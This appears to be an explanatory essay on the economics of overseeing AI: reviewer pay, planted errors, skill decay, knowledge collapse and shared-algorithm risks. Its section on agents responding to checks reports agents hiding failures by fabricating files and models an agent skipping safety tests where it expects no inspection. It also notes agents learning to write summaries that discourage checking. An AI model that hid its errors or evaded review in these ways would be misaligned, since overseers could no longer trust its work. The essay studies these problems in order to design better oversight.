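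A small difference in skill can also reverse the reviewer's choice. At $125, someone who catches 81% of failures checks everything, while someone who catches 79% checks nothing. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) similarly finds that arbitrarily small differences in the ability to verify can lead to very different behaviour, in a model where workers choose how much to delegate and how carefully to verify.

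### The contracting paradox

In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon named this problem the "human-AI contracting paradox". Under the payment schemes they study, pay has to be inversely proportional to the AI's error rate, as in the example. According to a summary by Wharton, where both are professors, a company may then rationally delay adopting a better AI, use it without a reviewer, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

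The simple model shows when each choice makes sense. Suppose every failure that gets through costs the company $20,000. The last three columns give the company's average cost per item, including these losses.

| AI's failure rate | Payment needed (w) | No reviewer | Reviewer paid w | Reviewer whose effort is visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $42 | $600 | $161 | $121 |
| 1.5% | $83 | $300 | $143 | $61 |
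| 1% | $125 | $200 | $165 | $41 |
| 0.5% | $250 | $100 | $270 | $21 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | $20 | $1,254 | $5 |

A company choosing between the AIs in the second and third rows should take the less reliable one, because the lower pay outweighs the extra failures. Once the AI's failure rate falls below about 0.9%, the company does best without a reviewer. Further improvements in the AI then help the company again, but it gives up checks worth far more than the effort they take. At a failure rate of 0.5%, $1 worth of careful reading would prevent $80 of losses.

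Part of what the company loses goes to the worker. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, Colliard and Zhao (2025) study investment projects in which people and AI do different tasks. A better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the employer has to pay more to make effort worthwhile. In their model, AI can raise both this extra pay and the demand for workers.

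The paradox is much weaker when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. Suppose the 1% of failures are all in a recognisable tenth of the items. The AI then fails on 10% of the items in that group, and a payment of $12.50 for each item in it is enough. The company pays an average of $1.25 per item overall, instead of $125. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon calls knowing when to let the AI take a task a "third skill", beyond reviewing its output and fixing it.

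### Paying for catches

The company in the example pays mostly for items that the AI got right on its own. Suppose it instead pays for verified catches, meaning AI errors that the reviewer finds and corrects. Checking produces a catch in 0.8% of items, so the bonus still has to be $125, but the average payment is only $1 an item. If the AI fails once in 1,000 items, the bonus rises to $1,250, but the reviewer earns it a tenth as often, so the average stays at $1. A reviewer who cares only about average pay therefore need not cost more as the AI improves.

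This is consistent with the impossibility result of Yin, Su and Li (2026) in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, which covers payments that are never negative and depend only on whether the submitted work is correct. If pay is proportional to the number of correct items and the reviewer is risk-neutral, pay has to grow at least in proportion to 1/p. For any other rule that rewards accuracy, they prove a lower bound on pay that grows with the logarithm of 1/p. Random spot checks and comparisons with other reviewers do not avoid these bounds, but a bonus for catching errors does, because it also depends on whether the AI's draft was wrong.

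Even within their class of rules, a company can do far better than $125 by paying only if a batch of 100 items contains no failures. With an AI that fails once in 100 items, the reviewer has an 82% chance of earning the bonus if she checks everything and a 37% chance if she checks nothing. A bonus of $221 makes checking worthwhile and costs the company $1.81 an item on average. If the failure rate falls to 1 in 1,000, the cost rises to $13 an item, but a batch of 1,000 items brings it back to about $1.80. Payments grow without limit as failures become rarer only if the batch stays the same size. With these large batches, however, a careful reviewer has an 18% chance of earning nothing, and one who learns of an early failure has no reason to check the rest.

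Bonuses for catching errors work only if the company can tell real catches from invented ones. If it accepts 1% of invented catches, a reviewer who claims an error in every item without reading any of them earns an average of $1.25 an item with a $125 bonus, and $12.50 with a $1,250 bonus. In open-ended work such as written reports, whether a correction was necessary may be a matter of taste.

Instead of paying bonuses, the company could pay $1.25 an item and fine her $125 for each failure that gets through, which again costs it $1 an item on average if she checks. But the fine has to grow as failures become rarer. When the AI fails once in 100,000 items, the fine is $125,000, which few employees could pay. Economists call this limit on what a person can lose limited liability, and it is why the company had to pay for good outcomes.

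Risk aversion also brings back part of the problem. A reviewer who checks 10,000 items a year can expect 80 catches if the AI fails once in 100 items, and her $10,000 in bonuses will typically vary by about $1,100. If it fails once in 1,000, she can expect eight catches, and her bonuses will vary by about $3,500. At one failure in 100,000, she has a 92% chance of catching nothing all year, however carefully she works. A risk-averse reviewer will want extra pay to accept that uncertainty.

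### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose a remedy that deals with all three difficulties. The company replaces the AI's output with a wrong one in a small, random share of items and pays the reviewer a bonus for correcting it. If 5% of items contain a planted error, a bonus of $25 makes checking worthwhile, and the average payment is $1 an item however rarely the AI fails. The company knows which catches are real and doesn't need fines. A reviewer who checks 10,000 items can expect about 400 catches, so her total bonus varies by only about 5%.

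Planted items take time but produce no useful work, so a company shouldn't plant too many. For data labelling, Yin and colleagues derive the share that gives the most precise estimates for a given budget. With a fixed payment of $1 an item and a bonus of $16, that share is about 6%. They also simulated their full method, which chooses what to label as well as how to pay, on an election survey and a protein dataset. For the same precision, it cost about 80% less than the alternatives on the survey and about 70% less on the protein dataset. The simulated reviewers responded to pay exactly as the theory assumes, so the savings with real people could be smaller.

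The method fails if reviewers can spot the planted errors without checking everything else. A company can create these errors by altering the AI's output, which is easy but may make them look artificial, or reuse the AI's past mistakes, which look natural but may be scarce. Planted errors should also resemble harmful ones because reviewers learn from them. If the AI fails once in 1,000 items and the company plants errors in 5%, about 98% of the errors a reviewer meets are planted. She will become good at finding that kind of error, whether or not it is the kind that does harm. The company also has to remove every planted error she misses before it reaches a patient or a customer.

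### Experiments on effort

The concern that overseers will stop checking predates current chatbots. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes work by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues on how much authority to give an AI, since too much can make people less motivated. For instance, drivers might become lazy about checking their mirrors.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested the idea in a preregistered field experiment with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés. A random subset received an algorithm's recommendations. In Ethan Mollick's description, quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, the recruiters had to judge applicants' maths ability. Those with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none. This supports the prediction that people can make worse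 decisions when they work with a better AI. A company need not buy the worse AI for that reason, because it could also let the better one decide alone.

In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people also made less effort when the AI was confident. Studies disagree about whether paying people helps. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) concludes that people without a suitable incentive to verify recommendations tend to accept them, even when their own judgement would have been better. But bonuses aimed more precisely at the decisions where checking matters could also make people rely less on a clearly superior AI, since rewarding people for checking can easily end up rewarding them for disagreeing. In the radiology study, paying for accuracy made no significant difference, perhaps because the radiologists were already trying and didn't know how to combine the AI's evidence with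 their own.

None of these results confirms the formula c/(p × d). To test it, researchers would have to vary both the AI's failure rate and the reviewers' pay, and see whether cutting the failure rate to a tenth requires ten times the pay.

### When the AI responds to being checked

If an AI fails at random, its failures don't depend on what the reviewer checks, so she should check where failures are most likely or most harmful. An AI agent, however, may behave differently depending on what she checks. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which agents concealed failures, for instance by fabricating files. They warn that an agent able to predict what a person won't inspect could confine its problematic behaviour to those areas.

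Economists model this as an inspection game. In an invented example, an agent gains 2 by skipping a safety test unnoticed and loses 8 if the reviewer catches it. Checking costs her 1 and always reveals a skipped test, while a skipped test that she misses costs her 20. If she always checks, the agent never skips, so she is wasting her effort and should stop. If she never checks, the agent always skips, and she should start again. The only equilibrium is one in which both act partly at random:

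- She checks often enough that skipping gains the agent nothing on average. If x is the share of items she checks, (1 − x) × 2 = x × 8, so x is 20%.
- The agent skips just often enough that checking is barely worth her effort. If y is the share of tests it skips, y × 20 = 1, so y is 5%.

Surprisingly, a harsher penalty for the agent makes the reviewer check less often without changing how often the agent skips tests. If the agent loses 18 instead of 8, the reviewer checks only 10% of items, and the agent still skips 5% of tests. The skip rate depends only on the reviewer's costs and losses, so halving the cost of a check would halve it.

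The company can do better by committing to a rate in advance. If it checks slightly more than 20% of items whatever happens, the agent has no reason to skip any test, and the company loses about 0.2 per item on average instead of 1. If the agent gains 8 by skipping a test, the rate must be just above 50%. Within each kind of item, the company must choose which ones to check unpredictably, unlike the developers who always checked an agent's plan but not its code.

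Such a commitment is hard to keep, because checks that never find anything look like a waste of money. Planted errors help by giving the reviewer something to find even when the agent always complies. The model also applies to an agent without wishes of its own, since training that happened to reward undetected shortcuts could produce the same behaviour.

### When the company doesn't want checks

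So far, the company has wanted its reviewers to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that many companies won't. Their model compares the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on people's time and experience. The two costs divide work into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
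|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Catalini and colleagues expect the runaway risk zone to grow, because automation gets cheaper faster than verification. Companies will use AI in that zone without checking its output, since they keep the gains and other people bear much of the harm.

Suppose an AI earns a company $10 per task and causes $20 of harm on average, of which the company bears a quarter. Verification costs $5 and prevents 80% of the harm.

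| | Company's profit | Net benefit to everyone, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $0 | $0 |
| AI without verification | $5 | −$10 |
| AI with verification | $4 | $1 |

The company would verify if it bore more than 31% of the harm, which is the argument for making it liable. If verification cost $17, even a company that bore all of the harm would not find it worthwhile, but it would not use the AI at all. Catalini and colleagues also want standard incident reports and records that outsiders can audit, so that insurers can price the risk.

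Liability gives a company a reason to want checks but no way to know whether its reviewers make them. In the earlier example, the company bore the full $20,000 for every failure and still chose to have no reviewer once failures were rare. If the reviewer were personally liable, her penalty could be no larger than what she can pay, and fear of a ruinous fine could lead her to reject good work. A liable company would therefore still need planted errors or some other way to observe effort.

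The prediction that verification will fall behind execution is less certain for some tasks. A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language, so verifying proofs can get cheaper along with producing them. For work that needs a second opinion, Catalini and colleagues warn against simply asking another AI, which may have the same blind spots. If the second AI normally catches 80% of errors but shares the first one's blind spot for half of them, it catches only 40%.

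They also worry about where future reviewers will come from. People learn to judge work by doing the routine parts as juniors, and AI is taking over those parts. As evidence for this "missing junior loop", they cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put employment among young workers in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. In the 2025 study, the fall was concentrated where AI replaced people's work instead of supporting it, as the argument predicts. But these figures measure only employment, and whether companies will lack competent reviewers in ten years also depends on how they train the juniors they still hire.

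### Keeping reviewers able to check

Experienced reviewers can lose their skill too. *The Institutional Window* models a person who learns from working on cases in which the AI fails and whose skill fades with the cases she leaves to it. To keep her skill constant, *The Institutional Window* (2026) calculates that she has to work on at least this share of cases:

γ / (φ × p + γ)

Here φ is how much she learns from a failure, and γ is how much skill she loses with each case she leaves to the AI. If φ is 50 times γ, she has to work on 17% of cases when the AI fails in 10% of them, 67% when it fails in 1%, and 95% when it fails in 0.1%. A company that followed this rule would lose most of the time savings a reliable AI could provide.

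These figures assume that she learns nothing from checking a correct output. The required share still rises as the AI improves unless she learns as much from correct outputs as from failures, but its size depends heavily on how much she learns from them. If she learns a tenth as much from a correct output as from a failure, the three shares fall to 10%, 16% and 17%. Before deciding how many cases to reserve for its reviewers, a company would need to measure how much they learn from correct outputs. Letting the skill fade also raises the bonus needed to make checking worthwhile, which doubles for a reviewer who catches 40% of failures instead of 80%.

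Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of measures to support people who oversee AI agents. The last column relates each group to the incentive model.

| Group | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The reviewer records her own view first | Makes it harder to approve unread, but raises the cost of checking |
| Decision design | Software checks whatever needs no judgement | Lowers the cost of checking |
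| Behavioural monitoring | Planted errors, or tracking of review times | Makes effort partly visible |
| Training and exercises | Regular work without AI | Maintains the share of failures caught |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks and rotation | Makes careful checking less tiring |
| Role design | No volume targets, and no reviewer who benefits from approval | Removes rewards for approving |

Their paper is a position paper and doesn't test the measures together. They recommend combining several, and point out that breaks, rotation, audits and planted errors still work when a reviewer's own judgement is failing. They acknowledge that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people adapt to whatever it measures. A reviewer judged by the time she spends can leave a file open while she does something else. Falling review times may also be a sensible response to an AI that has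 improved. Planted errors are better evidence than review times because they test whether she finds anything.

Yin and colleagues would use those errors to set pay, whereas Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a miss could lead to a break, a different task or retraining. Tying pay to errors gives a reviewer a reason to hide that she is tired. Offering her a break instead removes that reason, but also gives her less incentive to try. A company could combine the two by paying for catches over a month and scheduling a break after a run of misses in one afternoon.

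Careless approvals can also change the AI. If developers use approval as a sign of success in training, an agent may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage checking. Mitchell and colleagues argue that training on people's approval can support oversight only if developers audit the approvals against an independent measure of how good the oversight is. One such measure could be the share of planted errors a reviewer catches. Developers could then leave out approvals from sessions in which she missed most of the planted errors.

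## Effects that build up over time and across many users

When a physician loses skill from lack of practice, as described earlier, she has more reason to rely on the AI and so practises even less. This is feedback, a change that brings about more of the same change. The loss may stop while it is still small or continue until she has no skill left.

### A skill that grows with practice

Suppose a physician's skill s is 100 if she has always read every scan herself. Each year she forgets a tenth of her skill, and practice adds up to 10 points, depending on the share e of scans that she reads without the AI:

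skill next year = 0.9 × s + 10 × e

The steady state, the level that stays the same from year to year, is 100 × e here. A physician who reads half of the scans herself ends up at 50, whether she began as a novice or an expert.

The outcome changes if the share she reads herself depends on how good she is. In an invented example,

e = s² / (s² + c²)

where c is the skill at which she would read half of the scans herself. A better AI means a higher c, since she has to be more skilled before reading a scan without it seems worthwhile. The steady states are now 0 and 50 ± √(2,500 − c²).

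| c | Skill settles at | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90 or 0 | 10 |
| 40 | 80 or 0 | 20 |
| 48 | 64 or 0 | 36 |
| Above 50 | 0 | None |

With c at 40, the tipping point is a skill of 20. A physician who starts at 25 practises enough to climb to 80, while one who starts at 15 gradually loses all skill. As the AI improves, a skilled physician declines slowly from 90 to about 50, and with further improvement she loses her skill completely. Going back to the old AI may not help, because if her skill has already fallen to 8, she is below the tipping point even with c at 30.

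### How general knowledge could collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to what a whole community knows. The working paper is purely theoretical and has not been peer-reviewed.

In their model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and personal knowledge, such as this patient's symptoms. Personal knowledge is worthless to someone who lacks the general knowledge to interpret it. General knowledge also goes out of date, because diseases and treatments change. The argument has four steps:

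- A physician who works through a difficult case learns about her patient and also a little about the disease.
- The community pools what its members learn about the disease, and later physicians benefit. Her own contribution is too small to help her noticeably, so she makes the effort only for the sake of the case in front of her. What she adds to the pool is a positive externality.
- An AI agent tells her about the patient directly. Her decision improves, but she gains less from her own effort and makes less of it.
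- The pool receives less new knowledge while the old knowledge goes out of date. With less general knowledge, personal knowledge is worth less too, so the next physicians have even less reason to learn.

Let X be the precision of general knowledge, Y the precision of personal knowledge, and P the chance that an estimate of a given precision is close enough to the truth. In the simplest version, the chance of a good decision is P(X) × P(Y). Her effort e and the AI both raise Y. General knowledge changes according to

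1/X next period = 1/(X + N × e) + D

where N measures how well the community pools what people learn and D how fast the truth changes.

Knowledge can collapse if the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%, is above 4. When little general knowledge is left, cutting its precision to a quarter halves the reward for effort and cuts the amount of precision lost to change to a sixteenth. At an elasticity of 4, effort also falls to a sixteenth and can just make up the loss. At a higher elasticity, effort falls by more than the loss does, so knowledge shrinks towards zero. An elasticity of 4 is a strong response, since a 10% cut in the reward would reduce effort by about a third.

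A better AI lowers general knowledge without destroying it if the elasticity is below 4, but above 4 general knowledge has a tipping point, and beyond a certain AI accuracy its only steady state is zero. The following figures come from putting invented inputs into the model's formulas, with the elasticity set to 5. An AI precision of 1 means that the AI gives a physician as much information about a patient as she gets without effort.

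| AI's precision | General knowledge right | Personal knowledge right | Both right | Tipping point for general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 68% | 63% | 3% |
| 0.15 | 90% | 72% | 65% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 78% | 76% | 60% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 78% | 50% | 36% |
| 0.55 | 0% | 79% | 0% | None |

The share of good decisions peaks at a precision of about 0.15, although personal knowledge keeps improving. Each physician's effort is tiny in this example and matters only because thousands of physicians pool what they learn. The collapse is slow. Even if everyone stopped learning at once, general knowledge would still be right 45% of the time after 10 periods and 16% after 100.

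Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the pattern is general, provided people have some minimum of personal knowledge without effort. Welfare rises with the AI's accuracy up to some level, which may be zero, and falls beyond it. Better pooling always raises welfare and lets a community tolerate a more accurate AI. But even with extremely good pooling, at an elasticity of 5, an AI only 20% more precise than the one that maximizes welfare would cause a complete collapse.

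### A cap on accuracy

The proposed remedy is for a regulator to add noise to the AI's recommendations. The regulator would first suppress them entirely, until people had rebuilt enough general knowledge to pass the tipping point. It would then allow them permanently, but only up to the accuracy that maximises welfare. In the example, the cap would be about 0.15, and the regulator would need the initial suppression only if general knowledge had already fallen below about 6%.

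The proof that this policy is optimal uses average welfare over an infinite future, so losses during a moratorium do not affect the result, however long it lasts. A real regulator would have to weigh those losses and would need to know the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, add that no developer has a reason to make its product worse, and that accuracy is hard to define well enough to regulate across countries. They prefer better pooling of knowledge that people have checked. The MIT Stone Center, which published the working paper, acknowledges in its summary that other policies might reduce people's reliance on AI.

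### Knowledge from other sources

The fall to zero assumes that general knowledge comes only from people working on their own cases. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that some experienced people teach and maintain knowledge for its own sake, and that an AI that answers personal questions doesn't remove their motive. Kallel and El Louadi think the model's weakest assumption is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. They point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are themselves new general knowledge.

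Acemoglu and colleagues analyse a steady inflow from AI-generated data and find that zero is then no longer a steady state, though a more accurate AI still lowers general knowledge. Robbins notes that expert teachers would have the same mathematical effect. The size of the effect is easy to calculate for the example. Suppose the AI has a precision of 1, far beyond the point of collapse, and some knowledge arrives whatever physicians do:

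| Inflow, compared with what physicians learned before AI | General knowledge right | Both right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 61% | 51% |
| 10% | 82% | 69% |

Without AI, physicians got both right 63% of the time. An independent inflow just a tenth as large as the old learning would therefore leave them better off with the powerful AI than without any. Complete collapse thus seems to be the paper's least robust conclusion. A serious decline is harder to dismiss, because an inflow of 1% still leaves decisions worse than before, and any inflow depends on a supply of experts.

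### Cognitive debt

Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, a preliminary preprint, models what happens to individuals. A person's skill grows with unaided work and decays without it, as in the physician's equation. Meng adds a quantity called cognitive debt, the stock of reasoning that someone has produced with AI and could not reproduce, check or correct alone:

debt next period = (1 + r) × debt + new debt from AI use − debt paid off by practice

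In Meng's simulation r is 10%, so existing debt grows by 10% per period even if the person takes on no more. Suppose AI use adds 3 units per period and practice removes 8. A debt of 50 then stays constant, a debt of 49 shrinks to zero, and a debt of 51 grows without limit.

The debt does no harm until the AI fails or meets a problem it can't solve. People can't see the debt, so they judge the risk by how often failures have happened. If each period without a failure lowers their estimate by a twentieth, an estimate of 30% falls to 11% after 20 such periods. They then use the AI more, which raises the real risk. Meng compares this with Hyman Minsky's theory of financial crises, in which calm markets encourage borrowing. After a failure, people under pressure to deliver may repair the damage by using even more AI.

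There is some evidence that people misjudge risk. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), which uses "cognitive debt" to mean a software team's loss of shared understanding, cites a study by Shaw and Nave. In that study, people who accepted AI output with little scrutiny became more confident even when the AI was wrong.

| | Knowledge collapse | Cognitive debt |
|---|---|---|
| What declines | Knowledge that a community shares | Each person's ability to work without AI |
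| When the harm appears | Gradually, even if the AI never fails | Mostly when the AI fails |
| What the worst outcome requires | Elasticity above 4 and no other source of general knowledge | Debt that compounds and people who misjudge the risk |
| Proposed remedy | Cap on accuracy, better pooling | Tax on AI use, regular tests without AI |

In both models, people use AI too much even if each of them uses it sensibly, because one person's learning also benefits others. This result requires little more than that externality and the assumption that using AI displaces learning.

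The spiral in Meng's model depends on further assumptions. Meng acknowledges that someone who understood how debt builds up would not necessarily feel safer after a quiet period. The proof that debt keeps outgrowing skill also ignores the possibility that practice might reduce the debt. Compounding is plausible only for some kinds of work. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that an unchecked idea in research is harmless until an experiment or another claim builds on it. Work in software and mathematics largely builds on earlier work in this way, but a physician's thousand unchecked scans don't depend on each other.

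Meng also predicts a reversal in which the most skilled people use AI most and end up less skilled than everyone else. This requires AI to help skilled people most, but a study of customer-support staff that Kallel and El Louadi cite found the largest gains among the less experienced. A reversal also seems unlikely to last, because people with less skill use AI less in Meng's model, so those who had fallen behind should start to catch up.

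### One AI with many users

Suppose n reviewers each estimate the same quantity, their errors have the same variance v, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is v × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m independent reviewers it would be v/m, so the group is worth

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent reviewers. A hundred reviewers with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 100/20.8, or about 4.8.

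| Reviewers | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

If the errors of any two reviewers who use the same AI have correlation r, the whole group is equivalent to at most 1/r independent reviewers. When r is 0.2, a hundred reviewers are equivalent to 4.8 independent ones, and hiring 900 more who use the same AI adds almost nothing. Giving half of the original hundred a different AI would nearly double the figure to 9.3 if the errors of the two halves were unrelated. The gain would be smaller if the two AIs were trained on much the same data.

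Shared errors also weaken second opinions. If two hospitals each independently miss 20% of tumours of a certain kind, a woman with such a tumour who visits both has a 4% chance that both miss it. If both hospitals simply follow the same AI, and it also misses 20%, the chance is still 20%.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual goes wrong. Two firms hire one person each, in random order, from the same candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The theorem has two conditions:

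- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice of either one is better on average than its second choice.
- The firm that hires second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will use regardless of what the other firm does, even though both would hire better people if neither used it.

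One of the ranking models in the paper gives a small example. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0. For the recruiters, every pair in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely, and for the algorithm 46% as likely. A recruiter then ranks the best candidate first 57.1% of the time and the algorithm 59.8%. The average value of a firm's hire is:

| The firm uses | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
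|---|---|---|
| Its recruiter | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm in both columns, so both adopt it and get 6.18 instead of 6.21. The firm that hires second must take the algorithm's next choice. Its own recruiter would have looked at the candidates afresh and might have noticed someone the algorithm underrated.

The harm in this example is small, and it occurs only if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. A much better algorithm helps both firms. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4% in one case and a fall from 0.552 to 0.551 with three firms. In another standard ranking model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there.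 These averages don't show what happens to an applicant whom every employer rejects because of the same mistake.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that one shared algorithm could combine the information of many separate ones and be more accurate than any of them. A single ranking that pools a hundred independent estimates would give every firm better information than it could gather alone. But the ranking needs a continuing supply of independent estimates, and firms that all rely on it have less reason to produce them.

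### What researchers have measured

Researchers have measured effects on individuals, mostly in small or short studies. In a 2025 experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues, 54 people wrote essays, some with ChatGPT, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), the ChatGPT users had the weakest connections between brain regions and felt the least ownership of their essays. Kallel and El Louadi report that most of these users couldn't quote from their own essays, and that they later did worse without the tool than people who had never used it. However, only 18 people took part in the later session, and neuroscientists disagree about whether weaker connections mean impaired thinking.

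*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) surveyed 299 students of science and technology. Those who used AI routinely because they trusted it reported less reflection and critical thinking. The paper raises the possibility that delegating to AI weakens students' abilities, which leads them to delegate more. A survey can't show whether using AI makes students less reflective or less reflective students use AI more. More senior students did not use AI more responsibly, which is a reason to doubt that people grow out of the habit.

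Studies of people at work usually measure what they achieve with AI. Meng cites an experiment in which professionals completed writing tasks 37% faster with AI, and another in which consultants did worse with it on problems beyond its abilities. The second result shows that people can misuse an AI while they have it, but not that the consultants had lost any skill.

There is less evidence on diversity. Acemoglu and colleagues report that ChatGPT users in the essay experiment wrote texts that were more alike. This is consistent with a higher correlation r among people who use the same AI, but only shared errors reduce the effective number of reviewers, and people can use similar wording without making the same errors.

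For whole communities, the clearest data come from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites and with regions where access was restricted. This fits the claim that people contribute less to the common pool of knowledge, but Kallel and El Louadi point out that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis. Society-wide collapse exists only in models so far, since nobody has yet observed the whole sequence in which people learn less, general knowledge declines and the AI's advice then gets worse.

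### When AI adds to skill

An AI can also make practice more effective. In the physician's equation, a year of full practice adds 10 points. If an AI tutor that explained her mistakes raised this to 20, she could read half as many scans and keep the same skill. If practice falls by a fifth, learning per scan has to rise by a quarter to make up for it. Meng proposes testing whether a use of AI builds skill by checking whether the person can afterwards do the task better without the AI.

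The benefits can reach the community too. An AI that helps a physician publish a report on a difficult case lets others learn more from the same amount of effort. Physicians could also spend the time they save on routine cases working on unsolved problems. Kallel and El Louadi add that people wrongly predicted mental decline after writing, printing and calculators arrived, but they accept that AI differs because it can replace the reasoning itself.

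People may also avoid this problem by checking what they copy. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues of Rogers' paradox, in which easy copying leaves a population no better off because too few people still learn for themselves. The paradox persisted when people could copy from an AI, but disappeared when they relearned a task themselves after the copied answer failed.

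In Acemoglu and colleagues' knowledge-collapse model, AI can improve the pooling of knowledge as it becomes more accurate. The improvement needed to prevent collapse depends on the elasticity of effort. With an elasticity of 5, general knowledge still vanishes at high accuracy if each extra unit of AI precision multiplies pooling by less than about 12. With an elasticity of 1, the threshold is about 1.6.

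The elasticity probably differs between occupations. Physicians have licences, liability and professional pride to keep them learning, while someone who only wants a spreadsheet to work may stop as soon as the AI can fix it. Kallel and El Louadi propose estimating the response by comparing companies or regions that introduce AI at different times. Researchers would record how much people contribute to shared documentation and public discussions before and after. They would have to distinguish people who contribute a little less from people who stop altogether, since the second group matters more for a collapse. They would also have to follow discussions that move to private channels. Such a study would measure the response over only a few years, and the long-run response could be quite different once training and professional norms have adapted.
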